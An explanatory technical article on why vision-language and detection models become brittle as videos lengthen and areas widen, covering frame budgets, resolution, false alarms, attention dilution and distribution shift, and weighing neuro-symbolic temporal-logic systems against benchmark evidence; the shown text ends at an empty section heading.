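# Why machine-learning models become unreliable over large areas and long periods, and whether neuro-symbolic systems help

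## What does it mean for a model to become brittle as data grow in space and time?

A machine-learning model is brittle if its accuracy drops sharply after a change that should matter little to the task. For models that interpret images and video, that change can be growth in the data. A model that handles a photograph or a ten-second clip well may fail on an hour of footage, a satellite image of a whole county, or images from a city missing from its training data. This matters for driving logs, security cameras and aerial surveys, which can cover long periods or wide areas. One proposed remedy is a neuro-symbolic system, in which a learned model detects what is present in each frame or place, and explicit logic then works out where, when and in what order things happened.

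The learned model is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its output is and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule for what a child looks like. Training fits the network to the examples, and only testing can show how it behaves on anything unlike them. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text, so a user can give it a clip and ask in plain English whether a child crosses the road.

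Symbolic reasoning works on statements instead of pixels. *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), from DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes it as problem-solving that uses symbols or follows rules to reach conclusions. Given the statements "a sign is visible" and "a child is present", a rule that joins them with "and" gives the same conclusion every time, and a person can check each step. But the rule can't detect the child, so something else has to supply the statements.

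Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*, give an example that shows how the two fit together. An engineer wants to know whether a self-driving car follows its safety protocol near schools, and asks for all scenes where a school-zone sign and children are visible until the vehicle leaves the zone. Part of that job is perception: is there a sign in this frame, and are there children? The rest is reasoning about time: do both hold together, and do they go on holding until the exit? A VLM that receives the whole recording does all of this inside one network. In the neuro-symbolic version a detector goes through the frames and gives each proposition (a statement that is true or false of a frame) a confidence score, and a separate procedure checks the resulting sequence against a formula:

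(SchoolZoneSign ∧ Children) U ¬SchoolZoneSign

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", and U means "until", an operator from temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic to deal with time. The formula has no term for leaving the school zone, so it treats the disappearance of the sign as the exit. If a lorry briefly blocks the camera's view of the sign, the formula treats the school zone as over.

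People who build neuro-symbolic systems disagree about what the term covers. In *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues report on a July 2025 seminar of 34 researchers. The core definition they settle on joins a learning component, which infers general patterns from particular cases, to a reasoning component, which infers particular cases from general patterns. They leave open whether the learner must be neural, how tightly the components must connect, and whether a large language model counts as neuro-symbolic by itself. If it does, the term covers most of current AI and leaves little to test. For video and maps, it is more useful to restrict the term to systems in which a learned model supplies facts or probabilities and an explicit symbolic procedure reasons over them.

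### Four things called scale

People who argue about whether models cope with "scale" often mean different things by it. One is extent, which is how much space or time a single input covers. A forty-minute drive has a greater extent than a ten-second clip, as does a county compared with a street. Another is resolution, which is how finely the input is sampled, in frames per second or ground distance per pixel.

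Extent and resolution trade off, and their effects are easy to confuse in experiments. A forty-minute drive recorded at thirty frames per second has 72,000 frames. Sampling one frame every ten seconds leaves 240, and a school-zone sign that stays in view for four seconds will more likely than not fall between two samples. If an experimenter lengthens the video but keeps the number of frames fixed, both extent and resolution change, and either might cause a drop in accuracy.

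The range of places and years in which people use a model is a separate matter again. Each input can stay small here. A detector that learned from Texas roads in summer may meet ten-second clips from Norway in winter, or from Texas a decade later. The general name for this is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes four forms, and the school zone can illustrate each:

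- Covariate shift: the inputs look unfamiliar but the task is the same. Snow covers half the sign.
- Label shift: the same things occur at different rates. Hardly any children walk past in August.
- Concept drift: the right answer for a given input changes. The authorities redefine the zone, and the old sign no longer marks one.
- Adversarial shift: somebody chooses the input to cause an error, for instance by taping over part of the sign.

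A long enough recording can contain some of these shifts. For example, a camera that runs from noon to midnight records the change in lighting. Extent and range of use are therefore hard to separate in practice, even though they are different concepts.

The fourth sense of "scale" is the number of parameters in the model. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals behind much of the work on this subject, uses this sense in objecting to the industrial trend towards "Giga- and Tera-scale models" with hundreds of billions of parameters. The next page expresses hope for symbolic reasoning "at scale", which must mean something else. Parameter count describes the model, not the data. The reliability problem concerns extent, resolution and range of use, and a bigger network is one possible solution. People who disagree about whether scale makes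 models better or worse may both be right, because they may be using different senses of the word.

### Brittle, inaccurate, untrustworthy

*Brittlebench* (2026), a test framework for language models, measures brittleness by changing the input in ways that preserve its meaning and counting only the resulting loss in performance. This separates brittleness from difficulty. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* defines brittleness as any degradation when inputs depart from the training data, which seems too broad because it would make a human driver brittle for missing a sign at night when the headlights fail. In *Brittlebench*, the loss on widely used benchmarks reached about 21%, and meaning-preserving changes accounted for up to half of the total variance in performance. Those figures are for text prompts, but the same criterion can be applied to video. If thirty minutes of empty motorway are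 added to the school-zone clip, the correct answer doesn't change, so a model that now gets it wrong is brittle. If the question becomes "how many different children appeared in the whole hour?", the longer video makes the problem harder, and a lower score alone doesn't show that the model is brittle.

The opposite of brittleness is robustness, which *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines as the ability to keep making reliable predictions under specified changes in the input, including sensor noise, weather and drift over time. A model can be robust to rain but brittle when its input gets longer, so a claim of robustness gives users little information without a list of the changes it covers.

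Untrustworthiness is different, because it depends on what a user can know about the errors. Suppose two models each search 1,000 drives. The first is right about 700 and attaches low confidence to nearly all of the other 300, so a person can check those. The second is right about 950 and is just as confident about the 50 it gets wrong. The second is more accurate, but a safety team might still prefer the first because it has better discrimination, meaning that its confidence is lower when it is wrong than when it is right. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the second model attached 95% confidence to every drive, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its user would still not know which 50 to check. In long recordings, the bad case is when accuracy falls as the video grows and confidence stays the same.

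A model can also be brittle when its stated confidence is high. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) describes high-confidence predictions that flip when a single group of evidence is removed. The paper also compares model types on four tables of personal and financial data. The type with the best headline performance also had the lowest score on the paper's fragility measure on only one of the four. This shows that strong performance and low fragility don't always occur together, but tables are very different from video, so the results don't show how often the two diverge in footage.

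Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that correct behaviour is not enough for trust in machines that act on their own, because trust also depends on how the machine uses its knowledge to make decisions. For example, if every test drive took place at eight in the morning, a system could find every school zone by relying on the low sun, then fail when somebody drives at three in the afternoon.

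### What the ANSR programme asked for

DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency) opened the ANSR programme in June 2022, and its call defines trustworthiness in the way much of this literature now uses the term. A system is trustworthy if it is robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", if an assurance framework gathers and analyses varied evidence about its safety and risk, and if it is predictable with respect to some specification (a formal statement of what it should do). On this definition a brittle system is untrustworthy, but so is a robust system with no supporting evidence.

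In the summary issued with its call, DARPA (2022) argues for combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning because each lacks what the other has. It describes learned models as opaque, fragile and dependent on unsustainable amounts of data and computing, while systems built on explicit knowledge allow assurance but do not cope with the uncertainty of the real world. According to the call itself, engineers can find faults in a neural network, but the only general repair is retraining, which may not remove the fault. They can add a monitor that switches to a safe fallback when the network malfunctions, but a brittle network triggers the fallback so often that the mission fails. Military users also tend to have little data and limited access to large computing centres, so DARPA did not want to wait for bigger models.

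The DARPA call also describes the limits of symbolic systems. Hand-written rules deal poorly with raw sensor data and don't cover situations their writers didn't anticipate. DARPA gives the example of Cyc, a decades-long attempt to write down common sense, which had reached tens of millions of rules and was still inadequate for many real tasks. Hitzler and colleagues likewise call symbolic systems "often brittle", so adding logic to a model may not cure its brittleness.

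The programme's hypothesis is that machine learning falls short because it cannot take in background knowledge and because it treats each data set as an independent, uncorrelated input. The second reason is the more relevant to long video. A child visible in one frame is almost certainly visible in the next, and a method that ignores this loses useful evidence. The hypothesis was still unproven, though DARPA cited two early results in its favour. In one, learned symbolic policies avoided crashes in an unknown environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects sit in a scene, with accuracy 30–40% above the baseline in several cases. As the call describes them, neither result involved recordings of increasing length or maps of increasing size.

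The same gap appears in the programme's targets. Evaluators would vary scenes in meaningful ways, such as changing the types of people and vehicles and how they move, and aim for a performance loss below 5%. This measures robustness to new content, but a system could pass and still fail badly in the second hour of a recording, unless the evaluators tested for that. DARPA remained interested in the combination after the call. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports on a newer programme, CLARA, which is meant to integrate reasoning components and large language models tightly from the start, instead of adding the reasoning components on afterwards, as is common in industry.

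### The two claims

ANSR funded part of the work by Choi and colleagues, whose paper makes both of the claims at issue. The first is that video-language models do well on short sequences but lose accuracy as the video lengthens or the query becomes more complex. The second is that they fail because they mix perception and reasoning about time in a single network, and that a system that separates the two avoids this loss. *A Challenge to Build Neuro-Symbolic Video Agents* (2025) repeats the case for separation, and *RT-NeuS* (2026) still builds on the same design.

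The first claim can be true even if the second is false. To establish the first, an experiment has to vary extent and hold everything else constant. For example, it could embed one school-zone scene in recordings of five, twenty and sixty minutes, keep the frame rate and the question the same, and compare the answers. Comparing a benchmark of short videos with a benchmark of long ones would not isolate the effect of length, because the questions differ too. For images, the experiment would widen the area covered while keeping the same ground distance per pixel. For range of use, it would test inputs of the same size from new regions and later years.

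Testing the second claim requires a comparison in which separation is the only difference. The cleanest version would run the same VLM on the same frames twice, once on the whole video and once frame by frame with logic applied to the outputs. The relevant measure is how quickly accuracy falls as videos get longer, although a system that scores 40% at every length would still not be useful.

Choi and colleagues ran a length test that comes close to this. Event A begins at the start of a video and continues until event B at the end, and the test is repeated with longer and longer videos. Their logic-based system kept a steady score up to 40 minutes, while GPT-3.5 had degraded by 500 seconds and GPT-4 declined sharply from about 1,000 seconds. The test differs in that the GPT models received a written list of the objects that a detector had found in each frame, and no video. Perception and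 reasoning were therefore already separate on both sides, and the language models declined anyway. Taken at face value, the result favours logic over the language models of that period for reasoning about long lists, and counts against the idea that separating perception from reasoning is enough to prevent the decline.

Scores also depended heavily on the detector. On "A until B" queries, with the same logic throughout, a system using the detector YOLOv8x scored 0.72 on synthetic videos stitched together from photographs, but 0.48 and 0.32 on real driving footage from the Waymo and NuScenes datasets. With Mask R-CNN as the detector, the Waymo score was 0.83.

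## Why would a longer recording or a larger area cause more errors?

The simplest reason is that the model never receives the relevant part of the recording. A VLM has a frame budget, the maximum number of video frames it takes in per question, and those frames are usually spread evenly over the recording. Thirty-two frames over 60 minutes are 112.5 seconds apart, so a 10-second event has about a 9% chance (10/112.5) of appearing in one of them. If the answer depends on two such events at unrelated times, the chance of catching both is under 1%.

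*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) compared its own system with GPT-4o and four other models, which received 32 frames each. Later work has used more frames. In the tests for *VideoNet* (2026), GPT-5.4 received up to 256. Spread over an hour, 256 frames would raise the chance of sampling a 10-second event to 71%, and of sampling both of two such events to 51%. For whole films, *NEST* (2026) describes a set-up in which Qwen3-VL receives 768 frames, about one every eight seconds. At that spacing, a 10-second event is always sampled, but a one-second event is still missed about seven times in eight.

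Very short events can decide an answer. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions that each depend on a brief event, such as a ball changing direction. In a sample, 88% of the decisive events lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. Denser sampling helped some models, but missing frames do not explain all the errors. In a subset that the team audited, many errors remained even where human reviewers judged the sampled frames sufficient.

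A larger budget is the direct remedy, and more training data can't replace a frame that the model never received. The alternative is to search for the relevant stretch first and sample only from that. *RT-NeuS* gives the chance of catching at least one useful frame as approximately

P(hit) ≈ 1 − (1 − E/V)^N

where E is the number of frames that show the evidence, V is the number of frames in the footage and N is the number sampled. For the 10-second event in an hour, with 32 frames, this comes to 8.5%. If a search first narrows the hour to the right five minutes, it rises to 66%. But the search has to look at frames too, and *FORTE* (2026) shows a case in which the fastener on a bag appears only between the frames that the search scored, so no later step could recover it. Searching also has little to offer when the question is about the whole video. On one set of such questions, the selection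 method in *HiMu* (2026) did 0.9 points worse than even spacing.

### Shrinking the picture

Developers can fit more into the same budget by shrinking each frame or image. Suppose an aerial photograph is 10,000 pixels wide and a car in it is 20 pixels long. Shrinking the photograph to a width of 1,000 pixels leaves the car 2 pixels long and reduces a 20-by-20 patch around it from 400 pixels to 4. Neither a person nor a bigger network can tell a car from a shed using those 4 pixels.

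In video, the shrinking often happens automatically. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) sets Qwen3-VL to sample two frames per second and caps the total at about 21 million pixels. A ten-second clip has 20 frames, so each can be roughly 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At two minutes and forty seconds, a clip has 320 frames and the limit falls to roughly 256 by 256 pixels each, so a road sign that was 40 pixels wide is now 10. A user who sees only the answer can't tell that the resolution has fallen.

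*Video Evidence Indexing* (2026) describes a method that shows a model low-resolution previews of a video together with a few selected frames at high resolution. Without the selected frames, average scores fell by 5.0 to 11.1 points. Some of that drop may come from losing the selection, which draws the model's attention to the right moments, rather than from losing the high-resolution detail.

A larger pixel budget removes this problem as long as the original is sharp enough. Without a larger budget, a system can first find the relevant part and then examine it at higher resolution. *Evidence-Driven Dynamic Visual Selector for Efficient Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes a system that raises the resolution only on relevant frames, for example to read the model number on a battery. In *LDDR* (2026), a frame can take from 256 to 1,024 tokens (the pieces into which a model breaks its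 input), so one sharp frame uses as many tokens as four blurred ones. Both methods depend on the first pass finding the right place. The aerial photograph could instead be cut into 100 tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and every tile examined at full detail, but that gives the detector 100 chances to report an object that isn't there.

### More chances for a false alarm

Shah and colleagues sample videos at three frames per second when they look for events, which makes 10,800 frames in an hour. A detector that wrongly reports a child in 0.1% of empty frames will produce about 11 false detections. If a child does appear for ten seconds and the detector catches all 30 of those frames, around a quarter of its detections are false. In ten hours of footage with the same single appearance, 78% are false, because the detector's error rate is the same but there are many more empty frames.

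In practice, errors tend to repeat across consecutive frames. A poster of a child looks like a child in every frame until the car has passed it, so requiring three detections in a row won't prevent the false alarm. If the errors were independent, that rule would cut the expected number of false alarms to about one in 100,000 hours.

A stricter confidence threshold also reduces false alarms but causes more misses. *RT-NeuS* sets its first filter loosely because later stages can remove a false match but can't recover a discarded frame. Choi and colleagues' system treats any confidence below a lower cut-off as zero and any above an upper cut-off as certainty, so it passes a high-confidence mistake to the logic as certain.

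This mechanism is a problem for the neuro-symbolic proposal, because a system that queries every frame is more exposed to it than a VLM that answers once for the whole video. VLMs also give false alarms. In *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*, Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about things that appeared nowhere in a video. On average, across four kinds of test, the models answered yes 9–12% of the time. But this rate is per question, so it doesn't automatically grow with the number of frames.

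A detector produces more false alarms when it processes more frames. More training data lowers the false-alarm rate, but the rate has to fall in proportion to the length of the footage to keep the number of false alarms from rising. To expect fewer than one false detection in an hour, the detector needs a rate below 0.01%, and over a day it needs a rate below 0.0004%. Tracking each object from frame to frame can merge a run of false detections into one, but that one is still an error.

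### Relevant material in a long input

Even when the budget is large enough and the event is in the input, the event makes up a smaller share of a longer recording. A ten-second event fills a sixth of a one-minute clip but only 0.3% of an hour. Inside a VLM, a step called attention gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If the relevant token gets 100 times the weight of an irrelevant one, it receives half of the total weight among 100 irrelevant tokens but only 1% among 10,000. A network can learn to favour the relevant token more strongly, so this dilution isn't inevitable.

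The best-controlled study of length uses text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) put all the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and padding in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the material word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Even blank space as padding caused losses, though the effect varied widely between models. On those exam questions, Claude 3.5 lost 68 points at the greatest length and GPT-4o lost one, while Gemini improved at school mathematics.

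Du and colleagues then masked the padding, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. Performance still dropped, even though masked padding can't draw attention away from the facts. Dilution therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the distance between the facts and the question seems to reduce performance by itself. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

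*Factorized Context Attention* (Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on the same frames while changing only how the models read them. It arranged 144 frames in a 12-by-12 grid. The model processed the question with one row at a time (12 consecutive frames) and one column at a time (every twelfth frame), then answered from the 12 most promising frames. With this method, InternVL3.5-2B's score rose from 46.4% to 56.3% on LongVideoBench, a set of questions about long videos. The 144 frames nearly fill that model's context window (the most it can read at once), taking up 36,864 of its 40,960 tokens. Qwen3-VL, which had plenty of room left in its context window, did not improve.

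The same team also tested videos too long to fit in the window by replacing one frame with an unrelated picture and asking about it. InternVL3.5-2B, which was limited to 144 frames, answered 75.9% of questions correctly when the video had 144 frames and 58.6% when it had 2,025. These scores imply about 29 questions at each length, so the difference is five questions. An even sample of 144 frames from the longest video would include a randomly placed picture only 7% of the time, which suggests that many of the remaining correct answers were guesses and that the drop in accuracy understates how much evidence was lost. Qwen3-VL-2B, which shrinks its frames and reads more of them, stayed near 90%.

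Other results are harder to interpret. *POINTS-Long* (2026) reports that general models stop improving at around 64 frames, while a mode that compresses the frames into fewer tokens keeps improving. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports the best scores at five frames per second and worse ones at 15 to 25, and attributes the drop to diluted attention. But one of the tested models has such a small context window that the extra frames may have overflowed it.

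There is also evidence that newer models have largely overcome the problem, at least for easy searches. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the developers' own test, which inserts one conspicuous frame into a long video. The largest model answered correctly every time for videos up to 30 minutes long and 99.5% of the time at about two hours. This tests whether a model can find something, but Du and colleagues showed that a model can find the facts and still fail to use them. In *MMLongCite* (2025), which also scores whether models cite the right evidence, moving the evidence from the ends of the input to the middle lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 6.4 points and Gemini-3-Pro's by 2.5. So this looks like a weakness that better training and architecture can reduce. Increasing the number of frames alone makes it worse, which is why adding frames to avoid missing evidence can disappoint.

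### More combinations than training can cover

Three different events can happen in 6 orders, five in 120 and ten in 3,628,800. A million training videos, each showing the same ten events in a different order, would cover 28% of the possible orders. Longer recordings contain more events, so a larger share of their sequences will be missing from the model's training data.

This argument depends on whether networks learn each order of events separately. A network that had learned what "before" means would not need to see every sequence, just as a person who can sort five playing cards can sort ten without having practised every shuffle. Some evidence suggests that current models lack such general rules. Chew and colleagues spliced unrelated material into videos, for example a McDonald's advertisement into a documentary with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and asked models whether Tyson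 was having McDonald's. On average, the models linked a person to something from the wrong segment 24–30% of the time, well above their rate for things that were absent from the video. An hour-long recording with 20 people and 30 actions has 600 possible pairings, most of them false, so models have many chances to make this mistake.

Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 256 did not reduce these errors for Qwen3.5 9B. Across the 11 models, the errors were more common when the two segments were close together, the opposite of what we would expect if length alone caused them. An agent built on GPT-5.5 made the error only 4–6% of the time, so the errors are not inherent to neural systems.

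A system that uses logic doesn't need examples of events in each order, because "until" means the same thing for any pair of events. But it may need a very large number of states. For every frame that passes its filters, the system of Choi and colleagues creates one state for each combination of true and false propositions, so two propositions produce 4 states and ten produce 1,024. With ten propositions, an hour of video at three frames per second could need 11 million states. The number of states grows only in proportion to the length of the video, but it doubles with each added proposition.

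A single image can also contain combinations that are unfamiliar to the detector. *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, a talk by Jha, a researcher at SRI International, gives scores for spotting objects outside their usual setting. On one dataset, a VLM scored 23 and his group's neuro-symbolic method scored 91. These figures come from an advocate of the neuro-symbolic approach, but they fit the view that architecture matters here. More frames don't help with novelty, and more training data helps only if the network learns the general rule from it.

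### Perception and reasoning in one network

Neuro-symbolic researchers such as Choi and colleagues blame failures on long video on the mixing of perception and reasoning. They argue that the network compresses the content of each frame into one long list of numbers, from which it is hard to recover exactly when something happened. This is a hypothesis, and it contains two claims that should be examined separately.

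One advantage of separating perception from reasoning is that errors are easier to trace. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a correct answer requires both correct perception and correct reasoning. Perception might be right 60% of the time and reasoning always right, or the reverse, or perception might be right 75% of the time and reasoning 80%. The final score is the same in each case, so an engineer can't tell from it which part to repair. In a separated system, the engineer can compare the detector's output with human labels and measure each part.

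That is a real advantage, but a single network can also be examined for the causes of its errors. *DataVista* (2026), which tests models on narrated videos of charts, does this by varying the input. Adding subtitles raised GPT-5's accuracy on videos over nine minutes from 59.4% to 66.9% and narrowed the gap between those videos and the shortest ones from 8.9 points to 1.4. Much of GPT-5's trouble with longer videos in that test therefore seems to have come from missing information. *CircuitProbe* (2025) examines a network's internal signals. When a video shows a person standing up, the signals for "sitting" persist after the movement has begun and only gradually give way to "standing", which suggests that the model describes frames one after another and doesn't represent the change itself.

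There is little evidence for the other claim, that mixing perception and reasoning in one network causes the errors. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) comes closest to supporting it. It reports that a model's attention to the video decays when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning, and that repeating the key frames in the input strengthens that attention again. This is one way reasoning can interfere with perception in a shared network, but the remedy keeps both in the same network.

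Running one VLM on whole videos, and again frame by frame with logic doing the reasoning, would show whether separating perception from reasoning helps, but not why. To find out why, experimenters could also replace the model's own detections with human labels, and have either logic or the same model reason over each set of facts. If mixing perception and reasoning causes the errors, accuracy should fall with video length in the whole-video version and hold up better in both versions that use the model's own detections. If the model's accuracy falls with length even when it is given human labels, the weakness is in its reasoning. If accuracy also falls when logic reasons over the model's detections, but not over human labels, the fault is in perception. A single network that stayed accurate on long videos after training on longer ones would count against the hypothesis that mixing is the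 cause, but a larger frame budget has no bearing on it.

### Wider use and unfamiliar inputs

The last mechanism is that using a model in more places and over longer periods exposes it to more unfamiliar conditions. Suppose that a detector is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 60% in unfamiliar ones. If 2% of its inputs are unfamiliar, it is right 94.3% of the time overall. If it is then used in more countries and the unfamiliar share rises to 30%, its accuracy falls to 84.5%, even though the clips are as short as before. A longer period also makes unfamiliar conditions, such as fog, more likely to appear. If fog has a 1% chance of appearing in any given hour, independently of the other hours, a hundred hours of recording have a 63% chance of including some.

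Adding training data from the new places works for conditions that somebody can collect in advance, but not for later changes such as next year's road signs. A larger frame budget only supplies more unfamiliar frames. Logic has no direct effect either, since it takes the detector's output as given, and Jha warns that models can be wrong with high confidence on inputs unlike their training data. An architecture can, however, flag unfamiliar inputs. Jha proposes that each layer should output a range of possibilities with probabilities, so that disagreement between layers exposes an unfamiliar input. He also describes combining several detectors of unfamiliarity. Each then needs a stricter threshold, because five independent detectors with a 1% false-alarm rate will together raise a false alarm nearly 5% of the time.

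Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure, as an example in Jha's talk shows. When half the view was blocked, a standard image network's overall accuracy on road objects fell from 89% to 79%, but its accuracy on bicycles, which made up about 1% of the data, fell from 57% to 2%. His group's neuro-symbolic system lost only two percentage points overall, but its accuracy on bicycles fell from 66% to 31%.

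## How much accuracy do current models lose as videos get longer?

On standard tests, a small model from early 2025 scores nearly 20 percentage points lower on videos of up to an hour than on short clips. The best models of 2026 show a much smaller gap, and in some comparisons none. Neither result measures the effect of length by itself, because longer videos usually come with different questions.

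The small model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. *Beyond Frame Selection* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on Video-MME, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, was 71.0% for videos under 2 minutes, 61.8% for those of 4 to 15 minutes and 52.1% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. *VideoTemp-o3* (2026) reports a similar drop for Qwen2.5-VL, from 70.3% on videos under ten minutes to 49.1% on those over twenty, and attributes much of it to the difficulty of locating the relevant moment.

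Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested a much newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which can process over a million tokens at once. They gave it whole videos at one frame per second, or one frame every two seconds if a video would not fit. It scored 84.1% on LVBench, where the average video lasts more than an hour, and 86.7% on NExT-QA, which uses short clips. They also tested it without the answer options, so it had to write its own answers. One AI judge marked 63.8% of these correct on LVBench and 63.2% on NExT-QA, while another marked 56.0% and 54.0% correct. The questions in the two benchmarks differ, so these results don't prove that length has no effect, but a model that couldn't process an hour of video would be unlikely to produce them.

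### What the questions demand

*OmniVideo-R1* (2026) and *Training-free Uncertainty Guidance for Complex Visual Tasks with MLLMs* (2025) describe how the main benchmarks work, and *Meta-Video* (Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues, 2026) gives average video lengths for several of them. The last row of the table covers the Video-MME team's successor to Video-MME (*Video-MME-v2*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Size | Length of videos | Questions |
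|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 900 videos, 2,700 questions | 11 seconds to 1 hour; the long group averages 41.1 minutes | General understanding, over six subject areas |
| LongVideoBench | 3,763 videos, 6,678 questions | Up to 1 hour; average 7.9 minutes | Find a moment that the question describes, then answer about a detail |
| MLVU | 3,102 questions | 3 minutes to 2 hours | Summaries, plot details, unusual events |
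| LVBench | 103 videos, 1,549 questions | Average 67.3 minutes | Memory and comprehension over long periods |
| Video-MME-v2 | 800 videos, 3,200 questions | Average 10.4 minutes; 99% under 20 | Linked groups of four, with eight options each |

A "long-video" score can refer to videos of eight minutes or of more than an hour. Questions also vary in how much of the video a model needs to answer them. Shah and colleagues give the example of asking what a man in an hour-long travel video grabbed after he boarded the plane and sat down. A model needs only the right half-minute to answer that, but it may need the whole hour to write a summary.

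Video-MME-v2 has shorter videos than its predecessor but is much harder. It scores questions in groups. In some groups, the four questions test one skill in different ways, and the score is the square of the fraction answered correctly, so three right answers out of four earn 56%. In others, the questions follow the steps of an argument, and answers after the first mistake don't count. Human experts scored 90.7 under these rules and answered 94.9% of the individual questions correctly. Gemini-3-Pro, the best model in the original tests, scored 49.4 and answered 66.1% correctly. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 51.5 and 68.2% in tests by Piercy and colleagues. That is 16 points below its LVBench score, even though the videos are about a sixth as long. Lucky guesses are less likely with Video-MME-v2's eight answer options than with LVBench's four, but most of the gap probably comes from harder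 questions.

The older benchmarks are now less useful for detecting a decline in frontier models' accuracy. *VideoAtlas* (Eltahir, Habibullah and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on the long videos in Video-MME of 65.3% for GPT-4o (a 2024 model), 77.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.8% for GPT-5. On the long videos in LongVideoBench, the open model GLM-4.5V scored 76.7% and GPT-5 scored 72.6%.

Small differences between such scores mean little. Jahagirdar and colleagues found that published Video-MME scores for the same copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B differed by up to 19.5 points because research teams used different prompts, software and numbers of frames. LVBench also had a faulty answer key, which Piercy and colleagues corrected for 20.5% of the questions after having people check it. Under the original key, a model that answered every question correctly might have scored only about 80%.

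### Length or difficulty

Longer videos can be harder because they contain more. *FCMBench-Video* (2026) tests models on videos of documents. As the videos lengthened from 20 to 60 seconds, accuracy at counting the documents fell sharply, while accuracy at naming the type of document stayed fairly stable. The longer videos had more documents to count, and a model that missed one would get the total wrong. The result shows a weakness in keeping a tally, but part of the decline would have appeared even if the same documents had been shown in 20 seconds.

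*OmniCompass* (2026) compared ten models on videos under 90 seconds and videos over five minutes. All ten were worse at finding when events happened in the longer videos, but results on other tasks were less consistent. The paper cautions that the two groups of videos also differed in content and target size. Still, it is plausible that accuracy drops most for locating events, because a model has more places to look in a longer video.

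Accuracy falls most steeply for brief events. In Liu and colleagues' test of momentary events, the models' average accuracy was 17% on videos of 20 to 60 seconds, 12% on those of one to three minutes and 4% on longer ones. The mix of questions also changed with length in this test, which may explain part of the decline, though sparser sampling alone would cause some decline.

A model that loses accuracy as videos get longer can still be better at long videos than one whose accuracy stays steady. On the narrated chart videos of *DataVista*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64.1% on the shortest videos to 59.0% on those over nine minutes, while GPT-4o stayed between 54.8% and 57.8% at every length. Claude's accuracy on the longest videos was still higher than GPT-4o's at any length. Someone choosing between them for long recordings should compare their accuracy at that length. The rate of decline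 matters mainly for predicting accuracy on even longer recordings.

### The same question in a longer recording

Eltahir and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of length. They took questions about the long videos in LongVideoBench and Video-MME and placed each source video at a random point among other videos to make a ten-hour recording. The questions and the evidence for their answers stayed the same. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, received 160 evenly spaced frames each time. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 49.2% on LongVideoBench and from 63.8% to 50.6% on Video-MME. Guessing would score about 25% on Video-MME, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing on that benchmark.

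This is good evidence that hiding a video in ten hours of footage lowers the accuracy of a model with a fixed frame budget, but weaker evidence that length itself does. Over ten hours, 160 frames are 225 seconds apart, so a 41-minute source video gets about 11 frames instead of 160. Missing frames could explain the whole loss. Adding a dozen unrelated videos can also make a question ambiguous, since "the man in the red jacket" may now describe several people.

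The team also tried replacing the frames with GPT-4o's written descriptions of short clips, which Qwen3.5 used to answer the questions. On Video-MME, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0%, because ten hours of descriptions often exceeded the context window and the software had to cut them. On LongVideoBench, where subtitles were available, accuracy barely changed, from 62.4% to 62.1%. In the shorter recordings, text did as well as frames on both benchmarks, so high scores on those recordings don't require much visual input.

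The team's own system, Video-RLM, has a model look at a grid of frames from the whole recording and then open the promising parts in finer detail. With Qwen3.5 as the model, its accuracy on Video-MME fell only 0.7 points, from 50.4% to 49.7% at ten hours. Qwen3.5 with 160 evenly spaced frames scored 50.6% at ten hours, so Video-RLM's smaller loss did not make it more accurate. With Gemini 3 Flash, Video-RLM did much better, scoring 69.1% on Video-MME and 70.1% on LongVideoBench at ten hours, down from 76.2% and 72.0%. The ten-hour test didn't include Gemini 3 Flash with evenly spaced frames, so it is unclear how much of Video-RLM's accuracy at that length comes from the search and how much from the stronger model.

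Tests that hide a single picture are easier. The near-perfect search scores in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* came from a test that kept the number of tokens constant by shrinking the frames as the video got longer. A conspicuous picture can still be recognizable in smaller frames, but small print may become unreadable. *Video Detective* (2025) similarly objects that one inserted image is a poor substitute for the scattered clues that a real question may need.

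### How much of the score depends on the video

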